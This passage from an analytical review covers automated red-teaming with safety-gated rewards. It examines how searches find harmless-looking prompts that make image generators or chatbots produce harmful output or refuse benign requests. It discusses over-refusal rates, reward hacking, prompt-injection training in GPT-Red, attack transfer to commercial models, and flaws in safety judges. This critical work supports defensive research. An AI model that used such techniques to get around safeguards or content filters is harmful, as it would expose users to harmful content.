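An unsafe prompt in a replay buffer does little damage to training as long as it keeps its zero reward, but reusing the buffer can change that reward. Lee and colleagues adapt their agent to a new target by recalculating the harm scores of stored prompts, which saves them from repeating the search. A gated system would have to apply the gate again during this step, or old unsafe prompts would count as successes.

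Stored prompts can also affect the reward for new ones. Zheng and colleagues describe a novelty bonus that shrinks the more a new prompt resembles past prompts in a buffer. If the buffer contains unsafe prompts, a safe prompt that resembles them earns a smaller bonus, which discourages the agent from exploring near the edge of the allowed set. The team can make the comparison with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, without keeping the unsafe text.

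Example memories need the most care, because the agent reads them when it writes new prompts. *ARES* (2026) describes a version of the FLIRT method that adds successful prompts to the list of examples the model sees before it writes the next prompt. If an unsafe prompt is on that list, the model can imitate it. A gate on a training reward can't prevent this because the method involves no training, so the safety condition has to apply to the list itself.

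Ma and colleagues rank the prompts in their memory by how harmful the resulting images were, with no condition on the text, and rely on other parts of the system to keep prompts from becoming explicit. In their test on sexual content, removing the memory's guidance cut the share of prompts that passed the text filter by 17 percentage points, to 37.83%. Examples of past successes can evidently help keep prompts looking harmless, if the examples look harmless themselves.

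An unsafe prompt can also end up in the target's training data. *Learning Diverse Attacks*, *Active Attacks* (2025) and *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) all fine-tune the target on attack prompts paired with refusals. Refusals suit hostile prompts, but training on harmless prompts paired with refusals would teach the target to over-refuse, so safe prompts need helpful answers without the harmful content. If an unsafe prompt gets into a dataset of prompts paired with helpful answers, the target may learn to comply with it. *Active Attacks* periodically trains the target on the collected prompts during the search, so a filter applied only before publication would come too late.

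### What to do with the target's outputs

The gate restricts only the prompts, so the outputs can still be very harmful. In the example, the share of the agent's prompts that are safe but produce a harmful output rises from 1% to 60% at β = 0.1. As the agent improves, the team has to deal with more harmful outputs.

Red-teaming an image generator can produce many images. Ma and colleagues start from 330 seed prompts and refine each over 20 rounds, with three images per round, or 19,800 images for each open model they test. They also had three annotators view and judge 3,520 pairs of prompts and images. In many countries, possessing certain kinds of images is a crime, even if the prompt was innocent.

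Searches for over-refusal largely avoid this problem, because their failures are only refusals.

Other projects can often delete the harmful output once the judge has scored it. Fine-tuning on good answers requires only the prompts and those answers. Methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers also need the bad output, as does anyone who wants to check the judge's scores.

Few red-teaming papers explain what happens to their attack data. Ma and colleagues say they don't release their prompts or harmful images because others could use the technique to get around moderation. But the paper prints several prompts beneath redacted images, and its code is public, so others could rerun the search.

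Lee and colleagues warn that people could misuse their method to attack commercial models on a large scale, because prompts found on one model often work on others. On average, 65% of the prompts from an agent trained against a small Llama model also succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a defence, they suggest filtering the target's responses with the same toxicity classifier used to train the agent. Their method did not require prompts to be safe, but filtering responses would be especially useful against safe prompts, which input filters are likely to let through.

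## What have gated searches found in image generators?

An image generator takes text and returns a picture, so testers can check the prompt and the image separately to see whether a safe prompt produced an unsafe image. Chatbots are harder to test this way because a judge often has to read the request to assess the reply, for example to tell whether a refusal was unwarranted. The prompt may also contain harmful material that the chatbot then repeats. An image judge can usually decide from the picture alone, and a text prompt can't contain the picture. The judge sometimes needs more context, as with a realistic image of an event that never happened, which misleads people only if someone presents it as real.

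Most of the studies below count an attempt as a success only if the prompt is safe and the image is unsafe. But they steer the search in different ways, and none trains an agent on the plain product g·s. Their results are therefore better evidence that such failures exist than of how much a gate helps find them.

### A weight on toxic wording

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early automated search, built at Amazon, for prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. A small language model reads a few example prompts and writes a new one. If either of two image classifiers flags the resulting picture, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, so later prompts build on earlier successes.

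In the main experiments, the score that decides which examples stay depends only on the image. With this score, an average of 85.2% of the prompts produced an unsafe image from Stable Diffusion 1.4, though only 57.1% of the prompts were unique. *ART* and Ma and colleagues both describe FLIRT as a method that looks only at images. That fits the main experiments, but the paper also tests a version that scores the text:

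score = image harm + λ · (1 − toxicity)

The toxicity score comes from Perspective, an online service that rates abusive language. The experiment compares λ = 0, which ignores the text, with λ = 0.5. This is nearly the reverse of a gated reward, because a prompt must produce an unsafe image to join the examples, while toxic wording only lowers its score.

The table shows the results for the standard model and for a safer version of it at four strengths.

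| Target | Toxic prompts, λ = 0 | Toxic prompts, λ = 0.5 | Unsafe images, λ = 0 | Unsafe images, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.7% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 53.6% |
| Weak safety | 43.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Medium safety | 11.5% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| Strong safety | 1.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| Maximum safety | 18.8% | 1.8% | 36.2% | 21.6% |

On the standard model, adding the text term lowered the share of unsafe images by about 40 percentage points, but it made the search better at finding non-toxic prompts that produce them. Without the term, only 17.3% of the prompts were non-toxic, so at most 17.3% could be non-toxic and also produce an unsafe image. With it, 53.6% produced an unsafe image and only 6.7% were toxic, so at least 46.9% met both conditions.

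The opposite happened on the model with strong safety. Without the text term, the agent's prompts were almost never toxic and at least 85.6% met both conditions, compared with at most 70% with the term. The term seems to help when the agent would otherwise use toxic language, and to reduce its success when it wouldn't. The evidence is limited because Mehrabi and colleagues used a single set of starting examples for this test. The jump to 98.2% on the weakly protected model suggests that results vary a good deal by chance. Perspective rates only the tone of the text, so a calmly worded request for a gruesome picture could count as non-toxic.

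Amazon's technical report on the Nova models (2025) describes a later adaptation of FLIRT that starts from prompts chosen by human evaluators. The company uses it to look for false refusals as well as prohibited output.

### Safe prompts from filtered training data

*ART* aimed to protect ordinary users, so it needed an agent that writes safe prompts by default. Google's Adversarial Nibbler project, which ran at about the same time, collected such prompts by hand, inviting the public to submit harmless-looking prompts that produced unsafe images. *ART* argues that this approach is expensive and exposes participants to disturbing pictures. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) later combined the two approaches, using language models to expand a set of human-written prompts 28-fold.

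To train its agent, *ART* searched a public gallery of generated images for 81 keywords related to seven kinds of harm. It kept a prompt only if none of three text detectors classified the prompt as unsafe and at least one of three image detectors classified its image as unsafe, which left about 15,600 prompts. The paper used these to fine-tune two models. One looks at the latest image and suggests how to change the prompt, and the other rewrites the prompt.

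*ART* filters the data before and after the search but doesn't gate the search itself. The pair runs for 50 rounds without any text check. Detectors judge the prompts and images only after the last round, and the paper counts an attempt only if its prompt passes.

Even so, 87.56% of its prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed all four text detectors in the final check. One of the four, Llama Guard 2, wasn't used to filter the training data, so the agent hadn't simply learned to imitate text that the other three accept. Training on safe examples can evidently achieve much of what a gate would.

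Of all the prompts, 56.25% passed the text check and produced at least one unsafe image in five tries, compared with 6.27% of the ordinary photo captions used as a baseline. The prompts' rate was slightly higher on two newer models, at 57.87% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 63.31% for Stable Diffusion XL.

A prompt counts as a success if any of six detectors flags any of its five images, which gives it 30 chances to succeed. If every check had an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, 26% of prompts that produced only harmless images would count as successes. The low rate for captions shows that the detectors do much better than this on everyday scenes. But the agent's prompts deal with subjects such as violence and self-harm, where harmless images are more likely to be flagged. *ART* also acknowledges that the detectors reflect the judgment of the people who labeled their training data. Most of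 the labelers for one detector were from North America, and the labelers for two others were three researchers from Asia.

### How the text condition changes the ranking

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, built a search whose objective requires a text judge to label the prompt safe and an image judge to label the picture unsafe. Their system, FGPI, gives the prompt, the picture and both verdicts to one vision-language model, which can read both text and pictures. The model explains what fell short and rewrites the prompt. The search ends when both conditions hold or it reaches its limit on rounds.

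A prompt must therefore pass the text check to succeed, but the agent receives the verdict in words rather than as a numerical reward. It then has to work out how to respond.

To compare FGPI with earlier methods, Xu and colleagues had each method produce 560 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated five images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if any of five detectors flagged it. The last column of the table shows the share of safe prompts that succeeded.

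| Method | Safe prompts | Unsafe image, any prompt | Unsafe image, safe prompt | Success rate among safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts, unchanged | 94.6% | 30.4% | 28.0% | 29.6% |
| FLIRT | 54.6% | 70.0% | 31.8% | 58.2% |
| *ART* | 92.7% | 56.4% | 50.9% | 54.9% |
| FGPI | 97.0% | 77.9% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

FLIRT beats *ART* by almost 14 percentage points when only the images count, but loses by 19 when the prompt must also be safe. FLIRT's safe prompts produced unsafe images slightly more often than *ART*'s, but it wrote far fewer safe prompts. Most of its apparent success came from 254 unsafe prompts, 84% of which produced an unsafe image. A search that ignores the text counts these as successes, although they reveal little about what happens to ordinary users.

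FGPI leads on every measure, but retries may explain some of its advantage, since it gets up to three rounds and stops as soon as it succeeds. In a separate test without starting prompts, 33.9% of its first attempts met both conditions, and 78.2% of runs had succeeded after three rounds of rewriting. If it had instead followed the first attempt with three fresh ones, each with the same 33.9% chance of success, about 81% of runs would have succeeded. Real retries would probably do worse, because some topics are harder than others. Still, only a comparison with plain retries could show how much the feedback helps.

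The share of safe prompts also depends heavily on the test. Both papers tested Groot, a method that rewrites unsafe prompts to sound harmless. *ART* tested prompts that Groot's developers had published, and 43.72% passed its detectors. Xu and colleagues ran Groot themselves and used a different set of text detectors, and 95.67% passed.

FGPI found failures in DALL·E 3, OpenAI's commercial image generator, as well as in open models. On DALL·E 3, 52% of first attempts combined a safe prompt with an unsafe image, and 84% of runs had succeeded after three rounds. The service's own safety system rejected only 12% of requests at the start and 6% by the end. Prompts that worked on one open model also worked on another 70% to 88% of the time, so developers can reuse them to test new models.

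Wang and colleagues come closest to training with a gated reward, although their ungated harm term still rewards unsafe prompts. They add a bonus equal to the harm score, which the agent earns only if the prompt and the image both pass the filters. Because the image must pass too, the bonus favors harmful images that a service would fail to stop. A developer testing a complete service may prefer this, but the bonus leaves out accidents that an image filter would catch.

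### A soft score with a strict success rule

Ma and colleagues guide their search, ADVPIE, with a score of 0.8 times the image harm minus 0.2 times the text harm. They count successes more strictly, requiring OpenAI's moderation service to pass the prompt and an image judge to label at least one of the prompt's three pictures unsafe.

The paper describes the text score inconsistently. The formula subtracts a score that should be high for harmful text, but the text judge's instructions define 1 as completely safe and −1 as completely unsafe. The program would have to reverse the sign before subtracting, which the paper doesn't mention. Without that step, the subtraction would have slightly favored unsafe wording.

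GPT-4o wrote the 330 starting prompts for the main experiment, 30 in each of 11 categories. Three automatic judges scored the results: Gemma 3, a general model from Google; LLaVA Guard, a specialised safety model; and SafeSearch, Google's commercial image filter. The table gives ADVPIE's success rates. Developers had trained the first two target models to avoid harmful images.

| Target | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch |
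|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.45% | 24.73% | 0.11% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.52% | 23.61% | 0.59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.71% | 49.64% | 1.21% |
| Stable Diffusion commercial service | 50.45% | 38.00% | 1.15% |

On FLUX, the result under Gemma is nearly 50 times the result under SafeSearch. Ma and colleagues explain that SafeSearch covers only a few kinds of content, mainly adult and violent images, and is cautious about flagging them. Gemma also guides ADVPIE's search, so the search may find images that Gemma in particular labels harmful. LLaVA Guard's figures are lower than Gemma's and more independent, because LLaVA Guard isn't used in the search.

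The categories also go beyond what most people would call harmful, and include political content, public health and spam, with elections and vaccination among the listed examples. On the commercial service, 47.5% of the political prompts and 31% of the public-health prompts counted as successes under Gemma. Some of these successes could be pictures that a policy restricts but that wouldn't upset anyone.

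ADVPIE beat the other methods in nearly every comparison, though often narrowly. Under Gemma, its success rate on FLUX was 58.71%, compared with 49.34% for FLIRT and 43.82% for *ART*. On Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLIRT did better, with 33.26% to ADVPIE's 30.45%. Ma and colleagues gave FLIRT ADVPIE's combined score to make the comparison fairer. They left the original FLIRT out of the comparison, so the results don't show how much the text term helped. They also left out the unchanged starting prompts, which already had a success rate of 28% in the FGPI study.

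In the smaller test on sexual content, with Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the target, 54.83% of ADVPIE's prompts passed moderation. The success rate, the share of all prompts that passed and produced an image Gemma classified as unsafe, was 37.67%, or about 69% of the prompts that passed. Removing either of the system's two main components lowered the pass rate to 45.17% or 48.33% and the success rate to 24.50% or 27.33%.

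Almost half of the full system's prompts still failed the text check, even though their wording affected the score. The weight of 0.2 may have been too low to keep the agent within the allowed set, but the test didn't vary the weight. The test also covered only one category, sexual content, on one model, and sexual content may be harder than most categories to describe in words that a moderation service accepts.

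### What people counted as a success

Ma and colleagues also asked three trained annotators to review 220 prompt-image pairs for each method on each of the four open models. The annotators judged whether the prompt would look harmless to a human moderator and whether the image was harmful, and a pair counted as a success only if both were true. The table shows ADVPIE's success rate by how many annotators had to agree.

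| Target | All three | At least two | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 34.0% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.0% | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 2.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |

The success rate on FLUX is 11.0% by the annotators' majority vote, compared with 58.71% under Gemma. Gemma's rate covers all the prompts and needs only one unsafe image out of three, while the annotators judged a different sample of pairs, each with a single image. If the three images for a prompt were independent, a rate of 58.71% could mean that as few as 25% of individual images were unsafe. This could explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

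The paper doesn't explain how the researchers selected the 220 pairs. If they drew them at random from everything ADVPIE produced, the annotators' figure estimates ADVPIE's overall success rate. If they chose only pairs that the automatic judges had counted as successes, the annotators disagreed with the judges on 89% of them.

The human figure also can't show which condition failed, because it combines the judgments of prompts and images. Suppose the two judgments are independent. If 90% of the prompts looked harmless to the annotators, a joint rate of 11% would mean that about 12% of the images were harmful, which would point to an oversensitive image judge. If only 20% of the prompts looked harmless, 55% of the images would have been harmful, which would point to a text check that misses unsafe prompts. Publishing the two rates separately would show which condition failed.

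The annotators also often disagreed with each other. On FLUX, 26% of the pairs received exactly one vote, 9% received two and 2% received all three. If each vote covers both conditions, the average annotator counted about 17% of pairs as successes.

The human results support ADVPIE's lead over the other methods. On FLUX, its majority rate was twice *ART*'s 5.5% and more than twice FLIRT's 5.0%. The human results give much less support to the paper's claim that its prompts "reliably elicit harmful visual content", and they cast doubt on the apparent benefit of safety training. The automatic judges found roughly half as many successes on the two safety-trained models as on the other two open models, but the annotators found about the same number on all four. With only 220 pairs per model, the differences between the models' majority rates could be due to chance.

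People label many images harmful when the prompts are openly unsafe. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) turned news captions into unsafe prompts, ran them on five open models, and had people evaluate 1,500 of the images. They judged the images harmful for 89.2% of gore prompts, 47.6% of sexual prompts and 43.6% of stereotype prompts. Some of the models were community versions without the usual content restrictions, so the study isn't a controlled comparison with ADVPIE. But its results make it unlikely that ADVPIE's low human scores simply reflect a general reluctance to call generated images harmful.

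## What have gated searches found in language models?

The most informative results for language models come from EVOREFUSE, which searches for harmless requests that models refuse. Wu and colleagues had people label the prompts it produced, which gives some idea of how often unsafe prompts passed its safety check. Several other systems also multiply rewards together or set them to zero, but most of their gates test something other than whether the prompt is harmless.

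### The search loop in EVOREFUSE

EVOREFUSE improves one instruction at a time over several rounds. GPT-4o does both the writing and the judging. The target is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each round has five steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the current instruction in several ways and explains, for each version, why the request is harmless.
2. GPT-4o then acts as the judge and reads each version together with its explanation. The program discards every version that the judge labels unsafe.
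3. The target answers each remaining version ten times, and the program scores how strongly it tends to refuse.
4. GPT-4o combines pairs of the four highest-scoring versions into two new instructions, which also have to pass the judge.
5. The highest-scoring instruction that passed becomes the candidate to replace the current one.

A candidate that scores higher than the current instruction always replaces it. A lower-scoring candidate replaces it with probability exp(−d/τ), where d is the difference in score and τ falls from 0.1 to 0.05 during the search. Accepting some lower-scoring candidates helps the search get out of dead ends. At τ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 0.1 lower has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 0.5 lower has less than 1%. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring instruction it kept in any round.

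Ideally, the score would be the log probability that the target refuses. Computing that means adding up the probabilities of all possible refusals, and any single reply is so improbable that a computer often rounds its probability to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore work with a lower bound:

log p(r | x, s) ≥ average of [log p(y | x, s) + log p(r | x, y, s)] + H

As before, r stands for a refusal, x for the instruction and s for the condition that the instruction is safe. The average is over the replies y that the target gives, and H measures how varied those replies are. The first term in the brackets is the target's confidence in its reply, and the second is the log probability that the reply is a refusal. The program leaves out H because it barely changes from one instruction to another. It divides the first term by the length of the reply and gives that term a weight of 0.03, and it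 gets the second term from a small public classifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score doesn't guarantee a higher probability of refusal.

Nothing in this score measures safety, so the condition s enters only through the judge.

EVOREFUSE's search is effective at increasing refusals, which is what it scores. Llama refused 13% of the original safe XSTest prompts. It refused 33% of the prompts EVOREFUSE produced from them after one round and 72% after five. When a different model did the rewriting and GPT-4o only judged, the rate after five rounds was 46%.

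However, the judge checks every instruction in the loop except the one the search starts from. If that instruction is harmful, the target may refuse it so firmly that no harmless rewrite scores higher. The algorithm, as Wu and colleagues published it, could then return the harmful original as the best result.

This matters because Wu and colleagues built their test set from 800 instructions in TRIDENT-Core, a collection of red-teaming data. After the search and a safety filter, which again used GPT-4o, 582 prompts remained. They don't explain why the other 218 dropped out, but some could have been starting instructions that the search left unchanged. In another experiment, the search started from XSTest's unsafe prompts, and Llama refused 75% of the resulting prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the search's ability to turn unsafe requests into harmless ones, but some of the refusals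 may have been correct if unsafe originals remained among the results.

### How often models refused

Wu and colleagues gave the 582 prompts to nine models, all released by the end of 2024, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. The table compares the results with those for two other sets, PH-Gen and the handwritten XSTest. PH-Gen is the fairer comparison because it comes from an older search method that the researchers also ran on TRIDENT-Core instructions.

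| Model | EVOREFUSE test set | PH-Gen | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 24% | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma 7B | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the search's target) | 65% | 7% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 19% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 45% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 74% | 28% | 19% |
| Average | 35% | 19% | 8% |

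On average, the models refused the EVOREFUSE prompts 85% more often than the PH-Gen prompts. Much of that lead comes from Llama, as expected, because the search optimised against it. The lead falls to 53% without Llama and to 30% without Llama and Claude. DeepSeek-V3 refused the PH-Gen prompts more often than the EVOREFUSE prompts. The EVOREFUSE prompts clearly work on models that the search never queried, but the 85% figure overstates their effect on those models.

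Refusals rose further when the researchers added a system prompt telling the models to refuse unsafe instructions. The models then refused an average of 57% of the prompts in the EVOREFUSE set, compared with 27% of those in SGTest, the next-best set. The system prompt may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers also raised the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, from 0.01 to 1.

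To find out why Llama refused, Wu and colleagues measured how much each word in a prompt contributed to the refusal. Words that people associate with crime or violence contributed most, even when the rest of the sentence made their meaning innocent. In several examples, the researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, and Llama complied.

A text-safety check can easily have the same weakness. If it reacts to alarming words the way the target does, it will reject the prompts the search is looking for. A search for over-refusal therefore needs a check that is more tolerant than the target.

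### What the judge was told

Wu and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, very tolerant instructions. They told it that highly trained hired workers had written the prompts and that "the vast majority of the instructions they create are harmless". They also told it not to rely on previous experience to assume that a prompt is harmful unless it was "absolutely certain". In fact, GPT-4o had written the prompts itself.

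The instructions also tell the judge to answer "unsafe" if the accompanying explanation doesn't establish well enough that the prompt is harmless. This rule and the earlier one give opposite answers when the judge isn't certain that the prompt is harmful and the explanation doesn't show that it's harmless. GPT-4o wrote each explanation to defend its own prompt, so the judge gets only the argument that the prompt is safe.

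GPT-4o's replies suggest that this framing matters a lot. Every prompt in the test set had passed GPT-4o's safety check, yet GPT-4o refused 27% of them when it received them as ordinary requests, and 53% with the safety system prompt. A judge that cautious would have rejected many of the set's most useful prompts. The tolerant wording avoids those false alarms, but it probably also makes the judge miss more unsafe prompts.

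### What people made of the prompts

Three language-technology practitioners labeled the prompts, and those in eight other sets, as safe, debatable or unsafe. They labeled a prompt safe only if it was harmless even out of context and hard to adapt for a harmful purpose. A prompt was debatable if its aim was unclear or it had obvious potential for misuse.

| Test set | How people made it | Safe | Debatable | Unsafe |
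|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | by hand | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| SGTest | by hand | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| EVOREFUSE test set | automatically | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| OR-Bench | automatically | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| HiTest | by hand | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| OKTest | by hand | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| OR-Gen | automatically | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| PH-Gen | automatically | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| PHTest | automatically | 86% | 8% | 6% |

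Wu and colleagues claim that their set is safer than all the automatically generated ones, but OR-Bench has identical figures. Most of the differences are also small compared with the disagreement between annotators. The safe share varied by about 3 percentage points either way for the EVOREFUSE set and by 7 for OR-Bench. The labels support the more modest conclusion that the search produced prompts that models refuse much more often than those in existing tests, but that are not noticeably less safe.

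In a set of 582 prompts, 2% is about 12 unsafe prompts and 5% is about 29 debatable ones. If a model justifiably refused all of them, they would account for 7 percentage points of its refusal rate. That hardly changes the result for Llama, which refused 65%, but more than half of Mistral's refusals could be justified, since it refused 12%.

The labels aren't enough to calculate the judge's miss rate, though, because they cover only the prompts it accepted. The miss rate is the share of all unsafe prompts that the judge wrongly accepted. Suppose the judge saw 900 safe prompts and 100 unsafe ones, and accepted all the safe ones and 18 of the unsafe ones. Only about 2% of the accepted prompts would be unsafe, but the judge would have missed 18% of the unsafe prompts. Estimating the miss rate would require labels for rejected prompts, or at least the number of rejected prompts, and the paper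 gives neither.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the safety judge. Wu and colleagues tested one version of the search without recombination and another without the score, and both did worse, but they didn't test one without the judge. GPT-4o already had instructions to keep every rewrite harmless, so the set might have been nearly as safe without the judge. Or the judge may have rejected many bad candidates. A run without the judge, labeled by the same three people, would show how much difference it made.

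The manual labels also cover only the test set, not the 3,000 training examples. If 2% of those were unsafe too, about 60 would teach a model to answer a harmful request. The model trained on pairs of better and worse answers did become slightly less safe, by 4.82% on the paper's measure, but unsafe examples are only one possible cause. Training a model to refuse less can also make it less safe, even if every example is harmless.

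### GPT-Red's validity rules

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is the largest system with a reward of this kind. Its gate checks whether the attack is legitimate under the rules of the exercise, not whether it is harmless.

Most of the training concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while working for someone else. Wallace and colleagues let the agent change only one such item, or a few unprivileged files, because a real attacker would rarely control more. Ordinary programs and language-model judges then check that the attack obeys the rules, which may require it to match the format of the text it replaces or stay below a certain length. An attack that fails this check earns a reward of 0, even if it works on the target.

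When the agent tries to get disallowed help from a chatbot, the reward has nearly the same form as g·s. The target's answer is graded by a rubric on how close it comes to the most harmful answer possible, and the gate is the two filters described earlier, one against attacks that already contain the harmful material and one against implausible conversations. Passing both doesn't make a prompt safe to store or share, since a plain request for something dangerous could pass them.

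Wallace and colleagues write that rejection punishes the agent for invalid attacks. As with any gate, this is true only while some valid attacks earn more than zero, and such attacks should become rarer as the targets improve. The graded rubric helps in the chatbot tasks because a valid attack can earn some reward for a slightly harmful answer.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models. The run took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, though Wallace and colleagues give no figure. They call it the largest published safety run of its type.

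OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, the researchers ranked a set of attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held back the stronger half. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out test, and 89% in the best case. In a separate prompt-injection exercise, GPT-Red attacked the finished model directly and succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts.

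These results are evidence that the whole procedure works, but they don't isolate the effect of the validity rules. Wallace and colleagues say they assessed the checks "qualitatively" and consider them highly effective, but they don't report how many attacks the checks rejected, how often the checks were wrong, or what happened to an agent trained without them.

The evidence is thinnest for the two filters in the chatbot tasks. All the robustness figures concern prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on getting disallowed help from chatbots. They also mention testing GPT-5.6 for over-refusal but give no results. Those results would be useful because a model that trains on many hostile prompts may start refusing harmless ones that look similar.

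The filters may be necessary. Wallace and colleagues say they added them to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. Retraining an agent of this size without the filters would be expensive, but researchers could learn something more cheaply by having people label a random sample of accepted and rejected attacks, or by running the comparison with a much smaller agent.

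### A safety score without a gate

Zhang, Li and Lu (2025), in *CrossGuard*, describe a red-teaming agent, ImpForge, whose reward does look at the safety of its text. ImpForge tests chat models that accept pictures as well as text. It looks for pairs in which the picture and the text are each harmless but together express a harmful request. The picture stays fixed while the agent learns to rewrite the text, and three modules score each rewrite:

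- The safety reward is the probability that the classifier Llama Guard assigns to the label "safe" when it reads the text alone.
- The semantic reward measures how close the meaning of the picture and text together is to that of the original harmful request.
- The overlap reward is higher when the words of the text have little in common with the picture.

The safety reward is a probability with no threshold, so text that Llama Guard rates as probably unsafe still earns some reward. The effect of this depends on how the agent's total reward combines the three scores, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify. If it adds them, high scores on the other two can make up for unsafe text, as with a subtracted penalty. If it multiplies them, unsafe text still loses only part of its reward.

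ImpForge also has a more basic difference from a gated reward, which is that it trains the agent without any responses from a target model. The agent's reward depends only on properties of the picture and text, and whether a pair makes a model misbehave is tested only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that the pairs would work on many models rather than exploit the quirks of one.

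With the same pictures, rewriting the requests raised the attack success rate from 9.8% to 70.4% on GPT-4o and from 9.0% to 44.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For both models, however, an attack counted as a success if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. That's a poor measure for an agent that learns to write harmless-looking text. If a rewrite loses the harmful meaning altogether, the model should answer it, and the answer will count as a successful attack. In one of the paper's three examples, GPT-4o's reply is little more than a description of some rubber mallets.

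The semantic reward should limit this problem, and another experiment suggests that many pairs did keep their harmful meaning. Zhang and colleagues used ImpForge's output to train a safety classifier, CrossGuard, and tested it on 167 handwritten pairs of the same type. The classifier let through 60.33% of these attacks when trained without ImpForge's data and 5.39% when trained with it. Training on pairs that had become harmless would probably not have helped so much, unless it made the classifier reject inputs indiscriminately. CrossGuard still accepted most ordinary questions about pictures, which counts against that explanation, but those are much easier to recognise as harmless than questions that closely resemble attacks.

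None of the experiments removes the safety reward. Zhang and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with two simpler ways of producing the rewrites. They also compare training with and without ImpForge's data. ImpForge as a whole does better in both comparisons, but neither shows what any of the three modules contributes.

### Gates on relevance and commitment

Bullwinkel and colleagues use multiplication as a gate, but they apply it to the target's reply. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rates whether the reply addresses the harmful objective, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The reward combines these ratings using multiplication, so a reply scores high only if it addresses the objective and is also either harmful or detailed. An agent therefore can't get a reward by provoking harmful text on another subject.

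The agent's prompt earns a separate reward, which is higher when the prompt is coherent, follows the assigned strategy and stays faithful to the harmful objective. Adapting the system to write only harmless prompts would require changing this reward as well as adding a prompt-safety gate, because moving towards harmless requests would lower the agent's reward for faithfulness.

Some of the agents reason in writing before they produce a prompt, and they get a third reward for this reasoning. A separate gate sets this reward to zero if the agent backs out of the task. At first the agent backed out almost every time and the reward was close to zero, but it began to rise after about ten training steps. A gate that rejects nearly everything at the start therefore doesn't have to stall training. However, this agent could learn from the other two rewards while the third was near zero, whereas an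 agent with a single gated reward would have no other reward to learn from.

The best of the trained agents, with up to five turns of conversation, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% of the objectives in one benchmark and 91% in another. These figures aren't comparable with those from searches that require safe prompts, because here a prompt that openly asks for harm counts as a success if it works.

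Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, repeating each test three times, to see how each part affected the target's training. When they replaced the separate normalisation of each reward with a plain weighted sum, attacks from a public collection called WildJailbreak succeeded against the trained target 30.4% of the time instead of 21.8%. This difference could be chance, because the three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.9 percentage points. They did not test replacing the multiplication inside the rewards with addition, so the relevance gate's usefulness remains a reasonable assumption.

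### When the reward reads the query's harmfulness

Self-RedTeam, a 2025 system, has a single model play both attacker and target in a zero-sum game. Its reward takes into account how harmful the attacker's query is. A game like this can use that information to score refusals, since whether the target should refuse depends on whether the query was harmful. A harmfulness label used this way helps decide who wins the round, but it isn't a prompt-safety gate, because it doesn't keep harmful queries out of the data and the attacker may earn as much from them as from harmless ones.

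Bullwinkel and colleagues include Self-RedTeam in a comparison of target models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, using two public tests, XSTest and HarmBench. The original model complied with 95.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. After training with Self-RedTeam it complied with 82.8%, while the model trained with their own method stayed at 95.6%. Harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 18.8% of the time against the original model, 16.8% after Self-RedTeam and 8.1% after their own method.

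Reading the query's harmfulness evidently wasn't enough to prevent over-refusal in that case. The comparison can't show whether it helped, because the two systems differ in their training algorithms, their data and most of their rewards.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a simpler method to teach the target which requests it should answer. While training the target, they mix the agent's attacks with harmless requests from a separate dataset and reward helpful answers to the harmless requests. The agent never rewrites these requests, so no judge has to decide during training whether they are still harmless.

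## What goes wrong when the check is a classifier?

A gated reward restricts an agent to prompts that the check accepts. A classifier will accept some unsafe prompts, and these can make up a far larger share of the agent's successes than the classifier's published error rate suggests. One reason is that the classifier may measure something other than what the designers mean by "safe". Another is that keeping only the prompts that made the target fail also selects for unsafe prompts that the classifier missed. An agent that learns from its rewards then writes more prompts like the missed ones.

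### What different checks measure

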